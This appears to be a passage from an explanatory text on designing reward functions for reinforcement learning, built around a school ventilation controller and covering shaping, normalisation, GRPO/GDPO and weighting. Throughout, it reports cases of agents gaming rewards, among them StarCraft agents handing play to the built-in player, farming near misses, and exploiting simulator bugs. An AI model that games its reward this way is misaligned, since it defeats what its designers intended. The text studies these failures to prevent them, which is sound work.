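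*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness in using a single value for the end of a run. A task can end in several ways, and perhaps only some of them count as success. The value learned in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is the same for all of them, because the algorithm gives the discriminator the same description of every ended run. At the school, the end of the day, a tripped switch and a shutdown for smoke would each need a separate value.

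Simulations of walking robots usually stop when the robot falls. Dharna and colleagues explain that if the run continued, a robot that had walked well for ten seconds would thrash about on the floor and collect penalties for wasted energy, and the learning algorithm would partly attribute those penalties to the good steps. But stopping the run also stops the energy penalties, so the reward function discourages falling only if a step taken upright brings more reward than penalty. The cutoff can also keep the algorithm from finding other ways to move. When researchers removed it in a 2024 project that searched for varied ways of moving, the robot dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the floor.

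A reward that counts what happens after the agent gives up control can also go wrong, if something else then does the work. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained for a 2019 benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over their units and played well enough to raise their rewards. A school controller that could hand over to the old thermostat might learn to do the same. The school might accept this if the thermostat works better, but it would have paid for a controller that leaves the work to the thermostat.

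### Farming a small reward

A positive reward at every step can also lead an agent to delay the event its designers want. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), Huck, Kaiser and colleagues trained an agent to find flaws in a factory robot's collision avoidance by controlling a simulated worker. While the robot was moving, the agent received up to 1 point per step, with more points the closer the worker was to the robot. A collision earned between 100 and 200 points, and ended the run if it revealed a flaw in the robot.

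Instead of causing a collision, the agent often walked up to the robot until the laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped back so that the robot started again, and repeated this until the run timed out after 30 seconds. The researchers added a rule that ended the run if the worker stayed near the robot too long without a collision, which reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. A near miss earns so much less reward than a collision that repeating near misses can give a higher total only over many steps. However, near misses are also much easier to find, and an agent may settle on them before it has learned to cause a collision.

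The researchers then changed the reward so that it gave the agent only the highest risk score of the run, on the last step, and they found no more farming. The new version caused more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 set-ups, compared with 19 for the version that added up the scores. Average computing time fell by 19 to 61 per cent. Huck and colleagues stress that these results come from one robot in one simulator. They also mention the opposite danger, that an agent might end a run early to collect a final reward, but they report no case of it.

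A reward based on the most extreme reading suits a search for rare events better than it suits ventilation in a school. Suppose the only penalty for stale air is the day's highest carbon dioxide reading. If c reaches 1400 at nine in the morning, the controller can let it return to 1400 for the rest of the day without further penalty.

### Rewards for an absence

When less is better, the best possible reading is zero. Unfortunately, zero is also what many broken sensors report.

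At 800 ppm, the school's air term contributes 0.15 per step. If the sensor fails and c reads zero, the term contributes its full 0.30, which adds 14.4 to the return over a day. Changing to a penalty doesn't help, because the term then rises by the same amount, from −0.15 to 0. A reciprocal is also at its maximum when c is zero. The error could be larger, because c is the excess over outdoor air. If the sensor's raw output is zero and the outdoor level is 420 ppm, c becomes −420 and the complement gives 0.379, more than it would for the cleanest possible room.

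Capping the reward doesn't help either. Amodei and colleagues observe that a cap wouldn't stop their imaginary cleaning robot from closing its eyes. With its eyes closed, the robot earns only what it would earn in a spotless office, so its reward isn't high enough for a cap to affect.

A missing reading causes a different problem from a false zero. Software that receives no value often skips the term, which is the same as adding zero. Zero is the best possible score in a penalty, so the agent gains whenever the reading disappears. It is the worst possible score in a complement, so the agent loses reward whenever the sensor drops out and will avoid dropouts if it can. Dropouts that the agent can't influence still change the relative weight of the terms. If a tenth of the carbon dioxide readings go missing at random and the power meter never fails, the air term counts for a tenth less relative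 to the power term.

Filling the gap with the last good reading creates another incentive, because the agent gains if the sensor fails just after a burst of fresh air. It seems better to mark the reading as missing and fill in an estimate that the agent can't easily influence, such as the airflow calculation described earlier. The software should also reject impossible values, such as c = 0 when thirty pupils are breathing out carbon dioxide.

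Some real agents have earned reward by making nothing happen. In one of their nine experiments, Pan and colleagues trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible, and used the game's own score as a stand-in for the true objective. The reward and the score mostly agreed. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator's clock keeps running, so the plane stayed out of danger and had no need to shoot.

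Pan and colleagues still count this reward among the four that did no harm. That is fair for the general trend, but no one could tell from it that some agents stood still. The reward depended only on survival and the absence of shots, so standing still satisfied it completely. A term for distance flown would probably have removed the incentive.

Dharna and colleagues recount two similar cases. In an early version of a hide-and-seek experiment published in 2020, the playing field had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going outside them. In a 2018 experiment, an agent practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate it. The agent had to survive monsters that throw fireballs, and it discovered movements that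 stopped the simulated monsters from firing, sometimes by making a fireball fade as it began to form. These movements don't have that effect in the real game, so a policy that relied on them would fail there.

### Clipping and curves

Engineers often clip a term so that it stays between 0 and 1. In the school's formula, the term would then be zero for any c above 1600 ppm, so the controller would get no reward for improving a room that stays above that level. Suppose it serves two classrooms with a separate air term for each, and has enough fresh air to lower one of them by 300 ppm. Lowering one room from 900 to 600 adds 0.056 to the reward at each step, while lowering the other from 2100 to 1800 adds nothing. The controller therefore sends all the fresh air to the room that already had better air.

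Without clipping, the term becomes negative above 1600. This restores the incentive, but the controller may again gain by ending a run early, because a step can now have a negative reward even with a complement. The designers might accept that if every run lasts a full day. Otherwise, they could replace the flat line above 1600 with a gentle slope, so that the controller would still prefer the better room.

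A reciprocal never reaches zero, so it needs no clipping at high readings, but it also gives little reward for improving bad rooms. With 1/(1 + c/400), lowering c from 400 to 300 ppm raises the term from 0.500 to 0.571, a gain of 0.071. Lowering c from 1600 to 1500 ppm raises it from 0.200 to 0.211, a gain of only 0.011. The same 100 ppm reduction adds almost seven times as much in the room that was already fairly fresh.

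The reciprocal also gives the controller a reason to make the rooms unequal. The average reciprocal is 0.333 if two rooms are both at 800, but 0.600 if one is at 0 and the other at 1600. A linear complement or penalty scores both cases equally. The school would presumably prefer both rooms at 800, and only a form whose penalty rises faster at high readings scores that case higher.

A squared penalty, −x², gives more reward for improving a stuffy room than for improving a fresher one by the same amount. With x = c/1600, going from 1600 to 1500 raises the reward by 0.121, more than four times the 0.027 gained by going from 400 to 300. Two rooms at 800 score −0.25 on average, while one at 0 and one at 1600 average −0.5. However, the agent gains little from the last small improvements near zero. For a task that depends on precision, such as moving a gripper onto a bolt, a reciprocal of the distance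 may work better because its slope is steepest close to the target.

### When trust depends on behaviour

The school's trust weight is fixed. If software instead recalculated the weight from the sensor's recent record, the agent might be able to change it, and the form of the term would determine the direction of the change.

At 800 ppm, the air term written as a complement is 0.5 × t × 0.5, where t is the trust weight. Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the term from 0.15 to 0.225, so the agent gains reward by making the sensor look more reliable. Written as a penalty, the term is −0.5 × t × 0.5. Lowering t from 0.6 to 0.1 changes it from −0.15 to −0.025, so the agent gains reward by making the sensor look less reliable. The reward rises in both cases without any change in the air. If the software assigns more trust to steady readings, a complement rewards holding the reading still, and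 a penalty rewards repeatedly opening and closing the vent beside the sensor to make the reading fluctuate.

In the reputation scheme of Varys and colleagues, the agent never gains from a poor reputation, because it makes penalties larger. For a sensor, designers could fix t before each run or account for reliability in the estimate, as described earlier.

### Paying for improvement

An agent may take a very long time to find good behaviour by chance if its reward hardly changes until it gets there. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which they call reward shaping. When the aim is to minimise a quantity x, the obvious choice is a bonus each time x falls.

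Rewarding only the falls in a quantity also lets a controller earn more by repeatedly raising the quantity and lowering it again. Suppose the school adds 0.1 to the reward for every 100 ppm by which carbon dioxide falls. A controller that keeps the room at a steady 400 ppm earns nothing, while one that lets the level rise to 1200 ppm and then flushes it down to 400 earns 0.8 and can repeat the cycle. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot, rewarded for cleaning up messes, that makes messes in order to clean them. Dharna and colleagues report a real case from the StarCraft benchmark, whose designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that grow back, and the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units when they had the chance.

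Charging for increases as well as paying for reductions closes this loophole. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number, higher for more promising states. A step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

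F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps almost everything cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second takes it away again, and so on, until the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential of the final state is zero, or the run never ends and Φ stays within bounds, the added rewards total −Φ(first state). The agent's policy doesn't affect the first state, so this total is the same for every policy. The added rewards may help the agent learn faster, but they can't change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward of any other form will change the best policy in some environments.

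Suppose Φ = −c/400 at the school and, for simplicity, γ = 1. A fall from 800 to 600 ppm earns 0.5 and a rise back to 800 loses 0.5, so letting the concentration rise in order to flush the room earns nothing overall.

The total reward from shaping depends on the value of Φ in the end state. Suppose two runs start at 800, where Φ is −2, and one ends with the room at 400 while the other ends with a fault at 1200. If the designers use the ordinary potential at the end, the first run gains 1 from the shaping and the second loses 1. This rewards the controller for a burst of ventilation just before the pupils leave. If Φ is zero in every end state, both runs gain exactly 2. The run with the fault loses 1 on the way from 800 to 1200 and gains 3 on its last step, so the fault brings no advantage from the shaping.

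If a training run stops at a time limit but the real task would continue, the last state isn't an end state. The learning algorithm should estimate the reward the agent would have received afterwards, and Φ should keep its ordinary value.

The difference between a complement and a penalty is a special case of this rule. If Φ is −1/(1 − γ) everywhere, F is 1 at every step, so adding a constant is harmless shaping in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, Φ has to become zero on the last step, which makes F on that step 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. This is the discounted sum of the 1s for the last step and all the steps that would have followed it. A complement with this final reward ranks policies exactly as the penalty does. Without it, the agent loses those later 1s by ending the run, which produces survival bias.

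*Active Alignments of Lens Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Burkhardt, Schmähling and colleagues, 2025) tested a difference of this kind as the whole reward for a simulated robot that positions a camera lens over an image sensor. A run ended when the image was close enough to a reference picture, or after 100 steps. One version of the agent received −1 for every step. The other received the amount by which the step had brought the image closer to the reference, and it learned to reach the target slightly faster.

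This doesn't test the guarantee, because the difference replaced the ordinary reward instead of adding to it, and the formula leaves out γ. Without discounting, that reward would give a slow route the same total as a fast one if both ended with equally good images. The agent had a reason to hurry only because Burkhardt and colleagues discounted later rewards. The plain −1 per step favours speed by itself, and termination bias does no harm in this task because the only way to end a run early is to align the lens.

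Shaping by a potential also preserves any flaws in the original reward. If the school's formula favours pointing a vent at the sensor, it will still do so after the designers add Φ, and the controller may learn to do this sooner.

The choice of form therefore depends mostly on how runs end and on which readings matter most.

| Task | Suitable form | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has a fixed length, such as a school day | Linear complement or penalty, which rank policies alike | That no fault can end a run early |
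| Finish as soon as possible, such as aligning a lens | Penalty for every step | That every way of ending without success costs more than carrying on |
| Keep going as long as possible, such as walking without a fall | Complement, or another positive reward for each step | That standing still or going in circles does not earn full reward |
| Stopping is sometimes right | Either linear form, with a separate value for each kind of ending | Whether the agent would stop in the cases where people would |
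| The worst readings do the most harm | Squared penalty without clipping | The total when the agent can end the run, since every step is negative |
| Precision near zero matters most | Reciprocal | Whether the agent neglects bad cases to perfect good ones |
| One extreme event matters more than the total | The highest value of the run, paid at the end | What the agent does after the extreme has happened |
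| The agent learns too slowly under the right reward | Potential-based shaping added to that reward | That the potential is zero in every end state |

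## Putting terms in different units on one scale

A designer can't add parts per million, degrees and kilowatts as they stand, because the result depends on the units. Suppose the school's controller tried to keep the sum of its three readings low. The slower fans would score 800 + 2 + 10 = 812 and the faster fans 600 + 2 + 14 = 616, so the controller would choose the faster fans. If the power meter reported watts instead of kilowatts, the totals would be 10,802 and 14,602, and the controller would choose the slower fans.

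Each reading therefore needs a divisor in its own unit, so that the units cancel. Almost any divisor makes the addition possible, but the choice also sets an exchange rate, which is how much of one outcome the reward gives up for a unit of another. Call the divisors S_c for carbon dioxide and S_e for power, and set every trust weight to 1. Each ppm then changes the school's reward by 0.5/S_c and each kilowatt changes it by 0.2/S_e, so one kilowatt offsets

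0.4 × S_c / S_e ppm

of carbon dioxide.

### Fixed ranges

The usual method is to divide by a range:

x = (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min)

Here X is the reading and x is a fraction between 0 and 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, call this the most common approach in composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one number, as university rankings do. The school's formula uses this approach with X_min set to zero.

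With ranges of 1600 ppm and 20 kW, one kilowatt offsets 32 ppm. If an engineer halves the carbon dioxide range to 800 ppm, one kilowatt offsets only 16 ppm. The value weights are still 0.5 and 0.2, and anyone who read only the list of weights would think that nothing had changed. In fact, halving a range has the same effect on the exchange rate as doubling the value weight. (It also means that a clipped term goes flat above 800 ppm instead of 1600.)

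The range often comes from a source unrelated to what the school wants. Suppose the engineer copies it from the data sheet of a sensor that measures up to 5000 ppm. One kilowatt then offsets 100 ppm. The faster fans remove only 50 ppm for each extra kilowatt, so the slower fans now earn a higher reward. The highest recorded reading is also a poor choice of range, because it may be the result of someone breathing on the sensor.

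### Reference values and money

A divisor is easier to check if it means something to the people affected. *PIRS* (2026), a method for controlling energy use in buildings, measures comfort with an index that predicts how people would rate the temperature from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot). It divides the size of the index by 3 and subtracts the result from 1, so the comfort term is zero at either end of the scale. The school could divide carbon dioxide by the level at which teachers start opening windows, and power by the power used under the old thermostat. These divisors also set a rate for trading carbon dioxide against power, but the staff can picture both amounts when they judge the weights.

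Some designers state the exchange rate explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017), the controller loses 1 point at each step if the occupant is uncomfortable. At every step it also loses its power use in watts divided by 30,000. The paper explains that a 1 per cent improvement in comfort is therefore worth 300 W. Readers who know nothing about reinforcement learning can judge whether that figure is reasonable.

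Money can also serve as the shared unit, and Knox and colleagues discuss using it for the rewards of self-driving cars. Suppose the school pays €0.25 per kilowatt-hour, so drawing one extra kilowatt for an eight-hour day costs €2. At 32 ppm per kilowatt, the reward implies that lowering carbon dioxide by 100 ppm all day is worth €6.25, or about 21 cents for each of 30 pupils. The school can then discuss whether that amount is too low or too high.

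If only one term is converted to money, the designer still has to make the difficult judgement of how much the other is worth. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) multiplies an office building's power use by the current electricity price, so the energy term follows the bill. Its comfort term multiplies the degrees outside an allowed range by a constant. The paper says that the weights should reflect what the stakeholders require, but it treats this constant as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers adjust along with the learning algorithm. How much a degree of discomfort counts against the electricity bill may then depend partly on which value made training work well.

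### Standard scores

A standard score subtracts the mean from each reading and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (X − mean) / standard deviation

Standardizing a sensor reading means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When these statistics are fixed, the subtraction only shifts the reward by a constant. The division sets how much a unit of one reading counts relative to a unit of another, so this weighting depends on how much each reading varied in the collected data.

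The table shows the school example with different divisors. The value weights are always 0.5 for air and 0.2 for power, and the standard deviations are invented.

| Source of the divisors | S_c | S_e | One kilowatt offsets | Favoured fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges in the school's formula | 1600 ppm | 20 kW | 32 ppm | Faster |
| Carbon dioxide range halved | 800 ppm | 20 kW | 16 ppm | Faster |
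| Upper limit of the sensor | 5000 ppm | 20 kW | 100 ppm | Slower |
| Standard deviations, steady air | 50 ppm | 4 kW | 5 ppm | Faster |
| Standard deviations, erratic air | 600 ppm | 4 kW | 60 ppm | Slower |

The last two rows show a drawback of standard scores. If air quality varied widely under the old controller, each ppm counts for little in the new reward. The school with the worst record on air quality therefore gets a controller that earns less reward for each ppm of improvement.

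Paruolo and colleagues see disadvantages in both methods. Scaling to a fixed range keeps scores comparable from year to year, but terms on the same 0-to-1 range can still vary by very different amounts. Standard scores give every term the same standard deviation, but they may work badly when a few readings are extreme, and scores from different years aren't comparable if the mean and standard deviation used to calculate them have changed.

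### Effective weight

A term affects training only through the differences in reward it creates between behaviours. Its effective weight is its share of those differences, which may be very different from its weight in the formula.

Suppose carbon dioxide varies by 80 ppm and power by 5 kW across the policies the school's controller tries. The air term then changes the reward by 0.5 × 80/1600 = 0.025, and the energy term changes it by 0.2 × 5/20 = 0.05. The energy term has twice the effect on the reward, even though its weight is less than half that of the air term.

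Stanley and Wang gave effective weight an exact definition in 1968, in research on psychological tests. As Paruolo and colleagues report it, the effective weight of term i in a total y is

ε_i = cov(y, w_i x_i) / var(y)

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the term and the total tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The terms' effective weights add up to 1. If the 80 ppm and 5 kW are standard deviations and the two readings vary independently, the effective weights are 20 per cent for air and 80 per cent for energy.

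However, ventilation improves the air and uses power, so the two terms tend to move in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.8, the effective weights become −33 per cent for air and 133 per cent for energy. The negative weight for air means that, among these policies, the total reward tends to fall when the air improves.

If 5 kW of fan power removes only about 80 ppm, or 16 ppm per kilowatt, a school that values saving one kilowatt as much as removing 32 ppm should turn the fans down. Doing so is a mistake if the school chose the weight of 0.5 because it wanted air to count for half of the result.

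Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011), in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, explain that the weights in a sum are rates of trade-off, although developers of composite indicators usually present them as measures of importance. To measure the importance of each statistic in two university rankings, they calculated the share of the variation in the ranking that would disappear, on average, if that statistic were the same for every university, then rescaled the shares to add up to 100 per cent. In the 2008 ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, employers' opinions had a declared weight of 10 per cent and a measured importance of 24 per cent, while the ratio of staff to students had a declared weight of 20 per cent and a measured importance of 9 per cent. The Shanghai ranking gave its six statistics weights of either 10 or 20 per cent, but their measured importance ranged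 only from 15 to 19 per cent.

Standardising each statistic wouldn't have fixed this, because correlations between the statistics also affect how much each one counts. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who standardises scores for publications, teaching and administration, then weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

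Paruolo and colleagues also tried to find weights that would give each statistic the importance its index's developers wanted. For most of the indices they examined, no set of positive weights could do so, because the statistics were too closely correlated.

Unlike the universities in a ranking, a controller changes its behaviour during training, so the effective weights change too and a designer would have to recalculate them. Effective weights help show which terms drive the learning, but adjusting the divisors to make them match the written weights would change the exchange rates between terms, which may have been right.

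### The Sinergym reward

Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, present a widely applicable simulator for training building controllers and publish enough figures to calculate effective weights for a real reward. In slightly simplified notation, the default reward is

r = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_T D

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses a reward with two penalties, one on the power P in watts and one on D, the number of degrees by which the room is outside the comfort range. The constants λ_P and λ_T scale P and D, and ω is the weight on power. For a simulated data centre with a comfort range of 18 to 27 °C, the paper sets ω to 0.5, λ_P to 0.00005 per watt and λ_T to 1 per degree. It says that a weight of 0.5 seeks a "complete balance" between comfort and power.

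With a weight of 0.5 on power, one degree outside the range lowers the reward as much as 20,000 W of power use does, which is more than the best controller's average of 17,221 W. An older version of Sinergym's *Rewards* page gives a default λ_P of 0.0001. At that value and the same weight, one degree lowers the reward only as much as 10,000 W does.

Campoy-Nieves and colleagues tried 108 settings and list the power use and temperature deviation of their ten best controllers. The best controller scored −0.4310 on average, with power accounting for 0.4305 of that penalty and temperature for 0.0005. These averages don't show which term decided the ranking. Applying the covariance formula to the figures for all ten gives effective weights of about 103 per cent for power and −3 per cent for temperature, so a designer could almost have ignored temperature when ranking them.

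This is because all ten controllers stayed inside the comfort range most of the time, and the reward treats 19 °C and 26 °C as equally good. That may be right for a data centre, but the comfort term is still needed to keep controllers from letting the servers overheat. Poorly trained controllers probably differed more in temperature, so the comfort term would have had a larger effective weight among them.

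The developers advise users to adjust the scaling constants for each building so that the two penalties stay similar in size. This makes sense when a larger building serves more people. But if a building uses twice as much power because it is badly insulated, halving λ_P lowers the penalty per kilowatt, so the reward puts less weight on saving power in the building that wastes the most.

The number of zones can also change the balance between comfort and power. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a reward of the same form but adds up the temperature penalties of eight zones, so a one-degree deviation in every zone is penalized eight times as much as the same deviation in one zone. Dividing the same floor space into sixteen zones would double the weight of comfort relative to power unless the designer also changed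 the constant.

### Scales that move

Software can normalize each term with a running mean and standard deviation instead of a divisor chosen in advance. This saves the designer from guessing a range, but it changes what earns reward.

Suppose the school's air term is 0.5 × (m − c)/s, where c is the current reading, m is the running mean and s is the running standard deviation. When a room is at 600 ppm and m is 800, the term is positive. Once the room has stayed near 600 for a while, m is also about 600 and the term is close to zero. It would eventually be close to zero for a controller that held the room at a steady 1500 ppm, too.

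A short derivation shows how little lasting improvement is worth. Suppose each step moves m towards the latest reading by a fraction α of the difference:

m_new = m + α(c − m), and therefore m − c = (m − m_new)/α

When the rewards for all the steps are added up, the intermediate means cancel. Before the division by s, and without discounting, the total of m − c is

(first mean − last mean)/α

With α at 0.01, the controller earns a total of 20,000 for lowering the mean from 800 to 600 ppm, and nothing more for keeping the air at 600 for the rest of the year. On a fixed scale, it would earn the same amount in 100 steps, or a little over eight hours, of air that is 200 ppm lower.

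Dividing by s causes a different problem. As the controller gets better at holding the air steady, s shrinks and small fluctuations have a larger effect on the reward. If the standard deviation of power is 4 kW, one kilowatt offsets 20 ppm when s is 200, but only 1 ppm when s has fallen to 10. The controller may then use an extra kilowatt to correct a fluctuation that nobody in the room could notice, or that is only sensor noise. It could also increase its total reward by letting carbon dioxide rise erratically while s is large and bringing it down smoothly while s is small, because the fall would then add more reward than the rise had removed.

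Sinergym offers a reward that scales energy and comfort separately, using moving averages of their largest penalties. The controller learns from this reward from the start of a simulation, but Sinergym's *Rewards* page warns that the reward is less accurate early on, before the averages have settled.

Scaling the total reward is less risky. The *Reward Wrappers* page of Gymnasium, a standard software library for reinforcement learning, describes a tool that divides rewards by a running standard deviation. All the terms share the same divisor, so a kilowatt always offsets the same number of ppm, although the same behaviour can earn different amounts early and late in training. To scale terms separately by measured statistics, a designer can calculate the statistics once, from a reference policy that the school already finds acceptable, and then keep them fixed.

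### Normalising within a group of answers

Language-model training often rescales rewards separately for each question. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

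Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a problem when the reward is a sum. Suppose an answer earns one point for each of two criteria, and the model writes two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages are again −0.7071 and 0.7071. An answer that meets both criteria gets no stronger signal than an answer that meets one. (Within a single group, a higher total still earns a higher advantage. The information disappears between groups.)

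Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.4142 and 1.4142. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow as more rewards are added.

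GDPO normalises each criterion separately, but this doesn't preserve every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO's advantages would not be zero. That is true for each criterion alone, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel when GDPO adds them.

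GDPO shares a weakness with standard scores, because the exchange rate between terms depends on their spread. In a constructed group of 16 answers, 8 are correct and 15 meet the length limit. Meeting the limit is worth 4 units of advantage, because its standard deviation is only 0.25, while being correct is worth about 1.9. If the one long answer is correct, its combined advantage is about −2.8, compared with −0.7 for a short wrong answer. GRPO would give the two equal advantages, since each meets one criterion. So GDPO can favour the short wrong answer even though the designer weighted both criteria equally.

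GDPO mostly did better in the experiments, by modest margins. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a version that does distinguish a total of 2 from a total of 1. Accuracy was 29.3 per cent, and the model never learned the format.

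In mathematics, models were rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had the higher accuracy in ten of the fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. The largest difference was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model got 29.4 per cent right with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. That model had got 29.8 per cent right before this training, so GDPO did not improve its accuracy, but it reduced the share of answers over the limit from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent.

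The written weights had little influence. Length was much easier to learn than correctness, and the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its accuracy fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit under either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With that change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

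Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it for a system that improves prompts for image generators. Both give the loss of information in GRPO as their reason.

### Whether the sum means anything

Cancelling the units makes the arithmetic possible, but some theorists doubt that this is enough. Barzilai (2013), in *On the Construction of Trust Metrics*, argues that a mathematical operation on measurements is valid only if it reflects an operation on the things measured. For example, adding two masses corresponds to putting two weights on the same side of a balance. Value has no such physical operation and no absolute zero, so Barzilai concludes that the sum of two values is undefined, even for one person using one scale.

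Dates are an example of a scale without an absolute zero. Adding 3 May to 10 May is meaningless, but the difference between them is seven days, and seven days plus two days is nine days. Barzilai accepts that differences can be added in this way.

That concession partly solves the school's problem. Its designers can fix a reference point for each term, such as outdoor air, 21 °C and zero power, and treat each term as the change in value from that point. Adding the changes must then correspond to a real comparison, such as a trade-off stated by the staff. Suppose the staff say they would accept 32 ppm more carbon dioxide to save one kilowatt and be just as satisfied as before. The two changes then cancel in their judgement, as they do in the sum. Moving a reference point only adds a constant, which is harmless when all runs have the same length.

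The staff's answer holds only if the trade-off is the same everywhere on the scale. They might accept 32 ppm more to save a kilowatt when the air is fresh but refuse when the room is already stuffy. In that case the air term needs to be a curve instead of a straight line. The trade-off between air and power must also not depend on the temperature. If it does, separate air and power terms can't represent it.

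Designers could avoid a common scale by comparing options in pairs. In a method that Saltelli and colleagues trace to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, the option that does better on a criterion gets its whole weight, and tied options split it. The faster fans would get 0.5 for air and half of the 0.3 for temperature, beating the slower fans by 0.65 to 0.35. The weights do measure importance here, and nobody has to choose a range. But the result would be the same if the faster fans removed 1 ppm and used another 10 kW, because the method ignores the amounts, which a controller has to weigh against each other.

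Barzilai's objection is harder to answer for trust weights. He found almost nothing written about how to construct a scale for trust, and he thinks trust means different things in different contexts. The staff can say how much stale air they would accept to save a kilowatt, but it is unclear what comparison would show that a sensor's trust weight should be 0.6 rather than 0.7. An engineer can, however, measure the standard deviation of the sensor's errors.

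## Setting the weights and combining the terms

The weights in a sum determine how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. With full trust in the sensors, the school's value weights make one kilowatt equivalent to 32 ppm of carbon dioxide. The weights in a driving reward also determine how much progress offsets one collision, whether or not anybody has thought about the figure.

So designers should ask people about trade-offs instead of importance, with questions like "Would you use another 4 kW to lower carbon dioxide by 200 ppm?" A question like "How important is fresh air, from 1 to 10?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify how much fresh air or how much power it would take. With the school's ranges, saving one kilowatt offsets a rise of 80 × (power weight / air weight) ppm. If the staff would accept at most 40 ppm more to save a kilowatt, the power weight should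 be half the air weight.

Guessing the weights is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft must land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and could see each clip's return after every change of weights. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward agreed with the expert. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on target in 63 per cent of test runs, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller. The five without the score could have worked it out from what was on their screens, and they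 adjusted the weights slightly more often, 50 times on average against 44.

### The procedure of Shi and Knox

Shi and Knox replace guessing with a procedure that starts from the task's goals. For driving, they suggest measuring those goals by the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars, the passenger's satisfaction and, as a stand-in for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). If an agent could game one measure, they advise adding others, so that it can game all of them at once only by behaving in a way that comes close to the real goal.

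This usually produces more variables than the reward needs. To choose among them, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives every variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer wants to represent.

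At the school, suppose the number of pupils and the airflow determine carbon dioxide, and carbon dioxide alone determines drowsiness and complaints about stuffy air. A carbon dioxide term then covers drowsiness and complaints, so neither needs its own term. Airflow and pupil numbers together cover all three and may be cheaper to measure. But covering the other variables only means determining them, so a weighted sum of the chosen variables can still rank situations incorrectly. Carbon dioxide depends on the ratio of pupils to airflow, while a weighted sum gives the same reward for extra airflow whether the classroom is empty or full. The designers would have to calculate the ratio and use it as the term.

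The last step finds the weights by asking people to choose between imagined outcomes. Take only air and power, and let w be air's share of the total weight, so that power's share is 1 − w. The first question is whether the staff would use another 4 kW to lower carbon dioxide by 320 ppm. Each change is a fifth of its range, so a "yes" means that

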